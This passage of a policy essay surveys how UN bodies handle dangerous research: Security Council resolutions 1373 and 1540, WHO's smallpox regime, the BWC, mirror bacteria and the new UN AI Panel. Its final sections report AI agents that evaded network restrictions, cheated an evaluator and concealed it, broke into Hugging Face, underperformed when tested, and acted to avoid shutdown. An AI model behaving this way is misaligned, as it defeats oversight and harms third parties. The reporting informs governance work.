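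For decades the Council used these powers against particular states or in particular conflicts, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait in 1990. But on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The order named no country and had no end date. Some of its requirements came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified at the time.

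The UN Security Council did the same for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004. The preamble to its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is itself a threat to peace, without tying the threat to any one event. The resolution places three main duties on all states. They must not support non-state actors who try to obtain such weapons. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or use them. They must also control the relevant materials at home, including by securing them and checking exports.

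The vote was unanimous, and Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the Council had moved faster than treaty-making usually allows. The negotiations began among the five permanent members. The talks were formally closed, but other states, journalists and campaigners could follow the drafts and comment on them, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

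Resolution 1540 does not cover a state's own weapons. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so its main prohibition does not apply to a government laboratory. It also leaves states' obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties unchanged. The five permanent members could therefore vote for it without giving up any of their own weapons.

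Small differences in wording determine how much of the resolution is binding. The Acronym Institute counts as enforceable obligations only the first three paragraphs, in which the Council says what states "shall" do. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* says that states must also report on their progress. The Acronym Institute's reading fits the text better, because the Council only "calls upon" states to report, a phrase it generally uses for requests.

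The Council set up a committee to receive these reports, at first for two years. It has kept extending the committee's mandate, which now runs until 2032. The committee can examine reports and put governments that need help in touch with those that offer it, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or punish anybody. Chatham House predicted in 2004 that the resolution's success would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get every country to carry it out.

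The results are mixed. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, which is impressive given that most of them had no part in negotiating the duty to do so. But a report contains a government's own account of its laws, with little evidence of whether officials enforce them. The committee's 2016 review found progress since 2011 but continuing gaps, notably in the security of biological materials. A binding resolution does not provide the staff that some governments need to write export rules for pathogens.

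### May the Council legislate?

Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows this kind of rule. The best-known defence is Stefan Talmon's 2005 article *The Security Council as World Legislature*. Talmon treats resolutions 1373 and 1540 as legislation because their obligations are general and abstract, like those of a statute. He argues that the Council may legislate as long as the rule serves international peace and security and is proportionate to the threat. Article 39 supports his view because it refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not say that the threat must come from a particular state or have already appeared.

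Critics reply that the Charter's drafters set up the Council to act as a police force. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers, because Chapter VII lets it respond only to specific situations, not to a general category of danger. In 1995, the appeals judges of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia remarked that the UN system had no legislature in the technical sense.

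Several governments raised a more political objection before the vote on resolution 1540. India worried that lawmaking by the Council would upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, doubted that fifteen states could legislate for everyone else, though it eventually voted for the resolution. The objection has some force, because the five permanent members and any four others could in principle write a rule for the other 184 states, and no court has a standing power to strike it down.

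States' behaviour since then supports Talmon's view. Nearly all of them have reported under resolution 1540, and the Council legislated again in 2014, when it required every state to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. Governments can comply with a rule without accepting the Council's right to make it, but their compliance makes that right harder to dispute.

The precedents give weaker support to a rule on research. By 2004 almost every government already condemned terrorism and biological weapons, so the Council was mainly filling gaps in an accepted prohibition. A resolution on dangerous research would restrict peaceful work that many governments fund and that the BWC encourages them to share. The threat would also be partly a forecast, since nobody has built a mirror bacterium or lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale. A critic could fairly object that accepting a forecast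 as sufficient grounds would leave few limits on what the Council could regulate.

### A resolution on dangerous research, clause by clause

Suppose the Council tried to extend the model of resolution 1540 to experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, and to the training of AI systems above a set amount of compute. Its main clauses might look like this:

| Clause | Closest precedent | What would be new |
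|---|---|---|
| 1. Declares that uncontrolled research of these kinds threatens peace | Resolution 1540 on weapons; a 2014 resolution on Ebola | The threat comes from peaceful, lawful work |
| 2. Forbids states to support groups that do the research without a licence | Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | The groups need not want a weapon |
| 3. Requires states to license private laboratories and AI developers, and to punish unlicensed work | Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | States must supervise permitted research |
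| 4. Requires controls on pathogens, synthetic DNA and advanced chips | Resolution 1540, paragraph 3 | Controls on compute |
| 5. Creates a committee to receive national reports | Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | Very little |
| 6. Forbids governments to carry out or license the most dangerous work | Orders to Iraq (1991) and Iran (2006) | The ban covers every state, including the permanent members |
| 7. Lets international inspectors check compliance | Inspections in Iraq after 1991 | Inspection of every state |

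Clauses 1 to 5 would mostly adapt powers that the Council has already used. Clause 3 would still be difficult to write. Resolution 1540 lets each government decide which laws are appropriate and effective, and the same approach could produce 193 definitions of a dangerous experiment. The Council could instead attach a technical list and let the committee update it, much as its sanctions committees keep lists of people and goods. But those committees normally decide by consensus, so one member could keep a new technique off the list.

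A licensing clause would also leave a large gap. If a government licensed a company to train an AI system above the threshold, the company would comply with clause 3 however dangerous the system was. A state laboratory would not need a licence. The first five clauses could cover a rogue biologist or a company that hid its work from the authorities, but they would do little about most frontier AI, which companies develop openly with their governments' permission.

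Only Clause 6 would therefore limit a government's own decisions. The Council has given individual states orders of this kind. In 1991 it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and the research facilities behind them, and in 2006 it told Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. Neither country was a permanent member of the Council. A general ban would also apply to American, Chinese and Russian programmes, and any of those governments could veto it.

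They might accept a narrower version, such as a clause that banned only the creation of mirror bacteria. This would take away little that any of them is known to want, yet it would be the first Council rule to forbid a line of research to every government. A cap on AI training, by contrast, would require the United States and China to give up something that both are spending heavily to obtain.

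## What UN bodies control in biological research

The UN comes closest to controlling a line of research in the case of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Scientists need permission from the World Health Organization (WHO) to experiment with the live virus, and they have to work in one of two laboratories, one American and one Russian. These rules are only recommendations, but governments have broadly followed them for more than forty years.

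### One virus, two laboratories

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A WHO vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977, which left laboratories as the most likely source of a new outbreak. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported holding the virus, according to *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009). In 1978 an accident at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people and killed one of them. Two years later the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, urged every country to destroy its samples or send them to one of four approved centres. By the end of 1983 only two known collections remained, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow.

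Governments had several reasons to agree. Most laboratories had little use for the virus once the disease was gone, and the Birmingham accident had shown the danger of keeping it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), many of the countries that had most recently suffered from smallpox greatly feared its return. The two superpowers gave up very little, because they kept their own collections. These were already the largest, since their laboratories had served as WHO's reference centres during the eradication campaign. The arrangement resembles the bargain that Trager suggested for autonomous weapons, in which a few states keep a dangerous technology and have a reason to stop everyone else from acquiring it.

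WHO had no power to check whether the other laboratories had really given up their samples, so it took governments at their word.

In 1999 the World Health Assembly approved a programme of experiments with live variola virus, which causes smallpox, and set up a committee of scientists to review each proposal. Tucker explains that a project had to offer a direct benefit to public health, have a time limit and lead to published results. After the committee's review, WHO's staff decide whether to approve the proposal. In 2018 they approved ten continuing projects, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). WHO's rules also prohibit anyone from genetically engineering variola or trying to produce the live virus from DNA, and no laboratory other than the two authorised to store the virus may hold more than 20% of its genome.

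Useful work has continued under these restrictions. In July 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, and scientists have developed safer vaccines under the programme.

WHO also sends a team to inspect each laboratory, in principle every two years, and assess 16 aspects of how it manages its risks. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits since 2009, eight to Atlanta and seven to Vector, the Siberian research centre to which Russia moved its collection in 1994 without WHO's prior approval. Some inspections have been late. More than four years passed between the inspections of Vector in February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

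The United States accepted international inspection of its smallpox laboratory even after it left WHO. It left on 22 January 2026 and withdrew its funding and staff, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Three months later, the CDC let WHO's inspectors into the laboratory. WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with lesser matters. The American government may have decided that a refusal would give Russia an excuse to turn inspectors away as well.

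### What the inspections cannot find

The inspectors check whether the two laboratories keep the virus safely, but they cannot show that nobody has taken a sample elsewhere. The virus survives for a long time when frozen or freeze-dried, a small vial is easy to hide, and scientists can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample.

Tucker writes that Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992. Alibekov told American intelligence that the Soviet Union had produced several tons of smallpox virus for use as a weapon, and that Vector had taken part. If he was right, one of the two governments that WHO had trusted with the virus was secretly preparing to use it in war.

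Some samples have been forgotten. In June 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 old vials labelled as variola, the smallpox virus, or suspected of containing it. Six contained live virus, more than thirty years after the country had supposedly gathered its stocks in Atlanta. WHO staff later watched the CDC destroy the samples.

WHO has also failed to get the two governments to give up the virus. In 1990 one of its advisory committees recommended destroying the stocks by the end of 1993. The Assembly later set a deadline of June 1999, then allowed research until 2002 and later extended the research indefinitely. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

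Those who want to destroy the remaining smallpox virus argue that it could escape, or that a scientist with authorised access could steal some. They add that a complete ban would make it simpler to condemn anyone found with a sample. Those who want to keep the virus reply that secret stocks are the greater danger and would remain even if Russia and the United States destroyed theirs. They also argue that new drugs might need to be tested on live virus. The case for keeping it for research has weakened a little. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that nobody needed live virus for further vaccine work, though most still wanted it for drug work. More important for the UN's wider prospects, WHO could regulate what two powerful countries did with the virus but could not take it from them.

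Most other viruses under similar controls have also been eradicated, or nearly so. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health restrict rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated in 2011, to approved laboratories. WHO asks countries to reduce the number of sites that keep eradicated types of poliovirus. No equivalent arrangement exists for influenza or coronaviruses, which thousands of laboratories study because people still catch them.

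### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018 two scientists at the University of Alberta and a colleague reported making horsepox virus, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but the experiment showed that a laboratory could make a virus of this type without the samples that guarded freezers are meant to protect.

A group of WHO advisers had already concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning, and WHO updated its rules on variola DNA in January 2016. The horsepox experiment broke none of these rules, because they do not cover variola's relatives. WHO leaves it to governments to put the rules into national law and cannot itself enforce the 20% limit.

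Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended their experiment. They had told WHO about their plans, obtained approval from their university and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They accepted that synthetic biology undermines efforts to protect people by locking up virus stocks. They favoured regulating the product, as Canada does by making possession of variola a crime, because they thought attempts to hold back a technology tend to fail. They added that the work still required advanced training and facilities that few people have.

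Inglesby (2018) replied in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that publishing the method had lowered the technical barriers to making smallpox and that the benefits did not justify this. He wanted more openness and stronger oversight for any research that increases the risk of a pandemic.

Both sides have a point, but Inglesby's argument fits the danger better. A law against possession may deter a university, but it is much less likely to deter someone who intends to commit mass murder. A government can enforce the law only if it learns about the virus in time, and the useful information may already be in print by the time it finds out. Noyce and Evans also wrote that most biologists had never heard of WHO's guidelines on variola, which is a practical weakness in the present system.

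Guarding the two collections is still worthwhile because it reduces the chance of theft or an accident, but it no longer guarantees that nobody else can obtain the virus.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose

For almost every other pathogen, the main international rule is the BWC. Article I prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents in types or quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, but it does not mention research.

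This wording does not go out of date because it defines what is banned by purpose, rather than by a list of organisms that would have needed constant revision. The drafters finished it before genetic engineering existed, but it covers a weapon made from an engineered virus or a mirror-image bacterium as fully as one made from anthrax.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention leaves most risky research lawful because it allows work done for peaceful purposes. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a genetic change to mousepox had made the virus deadly even to vaccinated mice. They had been looking for a way to control mice as pests, which is a peaceful purpose, but some people feared that somebody could alter a human virus in the same way. The convention doesn't limit how dangerous an experiment can be, so a laboratory could accidentally start a pandemic without its government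 having broken Article I.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge the purpose of research, particularly research on defence. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said they were studying a threat. Some arms control experts thought the project broke the BWC anyway, because its ban on weapons contains no exception for defensive work. The BWC has no body that could have settled the dispute.

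### Declarations that nobody checks

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention try to reassure one another with annual declarations, called confidence-building measures. These cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The parties agreed to make the declarations at review conferences in 1986 and 1991, but the treaty does not require them, and governments that file nothing face no penalty.

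More governments now submit declarations than a decade ago. CBW Events (2025) records 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 (from about 60% of the parties) and 101 in 2025 by mid-August. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the convention had 189 parties at that point and gained one more during the year, and Comoros and Kiribati were the latest to join.

Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list other problems with the declarations: doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, too little analysis, and restrictions on who can read them. The convention's four-person support unit collects and circulates the declarations but has no mandate to judge them. They have some value, because an honest government can use one to explain a new laboratory before its neighbours become suspicious, but a government with a secret weapons programme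 can leave the programme out.

The parties' annual meetings have not filled the gap. They held no substantive discussions in either 2023 or 2024, CBW Events (2025) reported.

### How the inspection protocol failed

Revelations about Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes made the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections look more serious. In 1991 the parties to the convention asked a group of government experts (VEREX) whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling and visits to laboratories. They reported in 1993 that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could make compliance clearer.

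A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to turn these ideas into a legally binding protocol. Negotiations began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-containment laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have routinely visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

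The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, gave several reasons:

- The protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, since biological work uses ordinary equipment that a cheat could hide or explain away.
- Visits could expose secret defensive research and the confidential information of pharmaceutical companies.
- The text could weaken the export controls that some countries use to keep sensitive equipment and pathogens away from weapons programmes.

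He added that further changes to the draft would not solve these problems, because the approach itself was wrong for biology. Other governments, including close American allies in Europe, had wanted to finish the protocol. But the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and few of them saw much point in an inspection system that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry, so the talks stopped. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

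The first American objection was largely correct if verification means proving that a country has no weapons programme, but the experts had never promised such proof. Supporters thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and harder, because a violator would have to keep a false story consistent across documents, staff and buildings. Opponents feared that a cheat could pass an inspection and use the result to deflect suspicion. Much of the dispute was about whether an imperfect check is better than none, which the parties have been unable to test because they have never had a check.

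Even a successful protocol would have only partly controlled dangerous research. Inspectors would have looked for evidence of weapons, and no rule would have allowed them to stop a peaceful experiment that could start a pandemic. The declarations might at least have shown other governments where the riskiest laboratories were.

### The new working group

For the next two decades the parties discussed national laws, disease surveillance and scientific developments, but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they agreed by consensus to create a working group that could recommend measures to strengthen the convention, including "possible legally binding measures" (UNIDIR, 2026). The United States welcomed the decision, though it had wanted more improvements than the conference accepted (US statement in EIN Presswire, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*).

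The old negotiations still have some legal standing. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the parties set up the new group without prejudice to the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group. Governments that still want a protocol can therefore say they never gave it up.

The working group covers seven topics: international cooperation and assistance; scientific and technological developments; confidence-building and transparency; compliance and verification; national implementation; assistance and preparedness in case of an attack; and the convention's organisation and finances. The conference that created the group also proposed two permanent mechanisms and asked the group to work out how to set them up.

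One mechanism in the draft text would review developments in science and technology. Its experts would serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, and a review group would report to the parties every year. The convention now has no regular way to examine a development such as mirror biology, and this mechanism would provide one. It would not give anyone the power to license or stop an experiment.

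The other mechanism would help countries obtain equipment, training and technical assistance for peaceful biology. Many developing countries regard this help as their benefit from the convention, since Article X promises scientific cooperation. Delegates have therefore kept the texts for the two mechanisms closely matched. The assistance mechanism's trust fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and in August 2026 delegates still disagreed about whether donors that do not belong to the convention, such as the European Union, could pay into it.

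CBW Events reported the support unit's calculation that 93.5% of the draft report was agreed or nearly agreed at the end of that session. The group may be further from success than this suggests, because the figure measures the quantity of text and governments often leave their most serious disagreements until last. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also explains that even the agreed paragraphs are provisional. If the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

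Transfer controls are among the oldest disputes. Exporting countries want to decide whether a shipment of equipment or pathogens might help someone make a weapon. Some importing countries see refusals as unfair restrictions on their development and want a way to challenge them. In August delegates agreed on the main text of a paragraph about transfer restrictions, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open. The same dispute would probably arise over any worldwide control on synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, even if nobody suspected the buyer of wanting a weapon.

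Delegates had also not settled when the new bodies would need consensus to act. Their decision could determine whether the science mechanism is useful, because a government might want to block a report on research it funds. Iran and Russia had raised objections in the group's recent sessions, though most delegations broadly supported the draft.

American policy is less clear. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. During the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held an event on using AI to implement the convention. In the negotiations, however, American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

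The passage on verification would only set up another group, open to all the parties, to discuss what verification might cover. Even if the report succeeds, laboratory inspections will still be some way off. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has suggested that next year's review conference put some decisions into effect immediately, because they might otherwise have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

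As of 5 December 2026, the outcome is unknown. The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, and the annual meeting of the parties from 14 to 16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, said in August that he was optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events considers the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using biological weapons, an obvious choice. That might help with investigations after an attack, but it would move the discussion further from research.

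### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It deals mainly with preventing outbreaks, preparing for them and sharing vaccines and drugs more fairly than during COVID-19. Laboratory safety is a small part of it. The article on prevention lists managing biological risks in laboratories among the areas countries should strengthen, to prevent accidental exposure, misuse and the release of pathogens. Countries are to do this in line with their own laws and capacities.

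The agreement does not say which experiments are too dangerous, require a licence for any experiment, or provide for inspections. It also states that it gives WHO's staff no authority to direct or change a country's laws. Governments included this clause partly to answer critics who claimed that the agreement would let WHO impose lockdowns, but it would also stop WHO from ordering a laboratory to halt an experiment.

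No country can sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until governments finish an annex setting up a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Negotiators had postponed this subject because it was the hardest, and they missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they said they still intended to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Three more rounds were due between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has no plans to join.

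The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, so that scientists can develop tests and vaccines. Poorer countries have good reason to demand a share of these products, since in the past they often supplied samples and then could not afford the medicines. But fast sharing also puts dangerous material and information in more hands, which could increase one of the risks that research controls would try to reduce. WHO did the opposite with smallpox, moving the virus into fewer laboratories. For a new disease that is already spreading, the benefits of sharing probably outweigh the added risk, provided that the laboratories receiving the samples are safe.

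### WHO's guidance on risky research

WHO's guidance comes closest to addressing dangerous research in general. In 2022 it published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, which covers accidents, deliberate misuse and dual-use research. WHO uses it to advise governments, universities, funders and publishers on how to identify a risky project and decide whether the benefits justify the risks. Unlike the BWC, the framework covers an experiment's possible consequences as well as its purpose, so a scientist with good intentions would still have to consider whether the work could cause a disaster.

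The framework is voluntary and leaves each country to choose its own laws and thresholds, so a project that one government refuses could go ahead under another. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Voluntary guidance does little to prevent it, except perhaps by bringing scientists' estimates of the danger closer together.

In June 2024, WHO added more specific guidance on laboratory security, which covers the genetic engineering of certain pathogens and includes a suggested model for national regulation. A month earlier, the World Health Assembly had adopted a resolution by consensus that called on governments to strengthen their laws and oversight and asked WHO to develop basic global standards and monitor progress. WHO's *Progress reports* records more than 14,000 downloads of the security guidance by early 2025. This shows interest in the guidance, but not whether any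 laboratory has changed its practices.

In a WHO survey, member states named inadequate national rules, weak oversight of research and a shortage of trained staff among their main difficulties. Some governments could not currently enforce a strict international rule even if they wanted to. In those countries, WHO's training and technical help may reduce accidents more than a new prohibition would.

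WHO has one binding instrument in force, the International Health Regulations. They require governments to report events that may become international health emergencies, whatever the cause, so a serious laboratory leak would have to be reported. But this duty begins only after something has gone wrong. The regulations also commit countries to build up their laboratories and disease surveillance, but they do not require researchers to get permission for an experiment.

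### Mirror-image organisms

The UN has an unusually early chance to act on mirror bacteria, because nobody has made one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They urged scientists not to create the bacteria and funders not to support attempts to do so, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not oppose all work on mirror-image molecules, some of which could make useful drugs.

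UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which advises the UN's science and education agency, similarly recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms in 2025. The committee's advice does not bind UNESCO's member states, and neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council has adopted such a moratorium.

The BWC parties have so far discussed the subject mostly outside their formal negotiations. In August 2026, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a briefing for diplomats, with speakers from WHO and Tianjin University in China. The programme published by UNODA (2026) suggests that the parties could follow the field through the proposed science mechanism and their annual declarations. These would give governments more information but would not require a laboratory to stop its research.

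A more direct approach would be to use the smallpox rules as a model. The World Health Assembly could recommend that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium and that related work undergo prior review. No country could veto such a recommendation, although the Assembly prefers to act by consensus. Governments would also give up less than they did with smallpox, because no one has any mirror bacteria to surrender.

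Smallpox research was easier to supervise than research on mirror bacteria would be, because scientists needed a physical sample and nearly all the known samples ended up in two buildings. A mirror bacterium would have no natural source, so inspectors would have no existing stock to guard. They would have to watch for the steps that lead to its creation, and many of those steps also have harmless uses. The United States, one of the countries best equipped to do the research, would also be outside WHO, the organisation making the recommendation. It still accepts smallpox inspections, so it might cooperate anyway, but WHO could not count on that.

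| Instrument | Binding? | Covers research or only weapons? | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO smallpox rules | No, though some countries have put them into national law | Research with live variola virus and its DNA | Yes, at the two authorised laboratories |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, for its parties | Weapons and their development; peaceful research is lawful | No |
| BWC annual declarations | No | Reports on some laboratories and biodefence research | No |
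| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Yes, for all UN members | Weapons sought by non-state actors, and the security of related materials | No |
| International Health Regulations | Yes, for their parties | Neither; they cover health emergencies, including leaks | No compulsory inspections |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not yet in force | Laboratory safety in general terms | No |
| WHO guidance on the life sciences and laboratory security | No | Research, including dual-use work | No |
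| UNESCO committee's advice on mirror organisms | No | Research intended to create them | No |

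## What UN bodies do about AI development

UN bodies have published principles, collected evidence and held meetings on AI, but none has rules for AI research comparable to WHO's rules on smallpox. A company can train a more capable system without asking the UN's permission or notifying it.

UN bodies began by agreeing on principles. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that covers every stage of a system's life, starting with research. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, drafted by the United States, which called on states to stop using systems that could not comply with human rights law. Neither text is binding. The American government of 2024 was also much more supportive of UN work on AI than the present one.

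### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a panel of scientists and a regular meeting of governments. The Secretary-General proposes the Scientific Panel's 40 members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The members do not represent their governments. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

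The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus but held a vote on the Panel's members. It approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel nevertheless has two American members, as well as two Chinese members.

The Panel can publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It cannot demand documents from a company, enter a data centre or order anyone to stop work. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger and possible responses but not tell governments which to choose.

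Both the Panel and the Dialogue are also limited to civilian AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interprets this as excluding the military aspects of biological and chemical misuse. This limit is awkward for dual-use research, because the Panel can study whether an AI system might help a terrorist make a pathogen but not whether the same system might help an army do so.

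The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, scientists and campaigners. Participants do not negotiate a treaty, but the co-chairs publish a summary afterwards. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), China's deputy foreign minister welcomed the two new bodies as a significant step forward. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* described them as the biggest effort yet to rein in AI, after three international summits that had produced only non-binding pledges, but neither body has the power to restrain a developer.

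### What the Panel found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. Confidence in a system's safety therefore depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because some models can detect when they are being tested and might then perform below their real ability.

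The Panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Current oversight does not cover several ways control could fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already violated instructions, and in laboratory experiments some did so to avoid being shut down.

The Panel was more cautious about biological misuse. It wrote that AI is gradually lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered pathogens. But it listed the subject among its evidence gaps, because scientists do not know how large the risk is or what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Governments could cite this passage to justify either waiting or acting. Clear evidence may come too late to be useful, a problem the Panel calls the evidence dilemma.

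The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The consensus makes it hard for a government to dismiss the report as one faction's opinion, but it probably also explains why the language is often general. For example, the Panel says that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of them, but it does not say what the rules should be.

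### The Hugging Face incident

In September the Panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which was much more specific. It examined an incident at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

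The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. People stopped the agents in this case, but Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

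Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and had neglected ordinary legal liability. They also found the Panel opaque. The first complaint is only partly fair, because the Panel said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The complaint about liability has merit. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful with its experiments even without inspections, although no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

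### The first Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities there, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute. The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety and human rights.

*Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, records much concern about safety. Panellists complained that developers often build safeguards without evidence that they work. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, said that the lack of capacity to oversee AI was one of the least-discussed divides between countries. Costa Rica's technology minister, who co-chaired the safety session, wanted shared standards that could connect different national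 approaches, rather than a uniform system. But no government promised to limit what its companies develop.

This is partly because the agenda also covered jobs, energy use, neglected languages and the safety of children, which many governments see as more pressing than an AI system escaping from a laboratory. The Dialogue does give a voice to countries that usually lack one. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

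### The Security Council hears the AI companies

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It held another in September 2025. Much of the 2025 debate concerned weapons and disinformation. Bengio also raised the loss of human control, but as a future danger. He said AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

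The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that the subject belongs to the Council because AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* gave another reason, that interacting algorithms might one day start a war.

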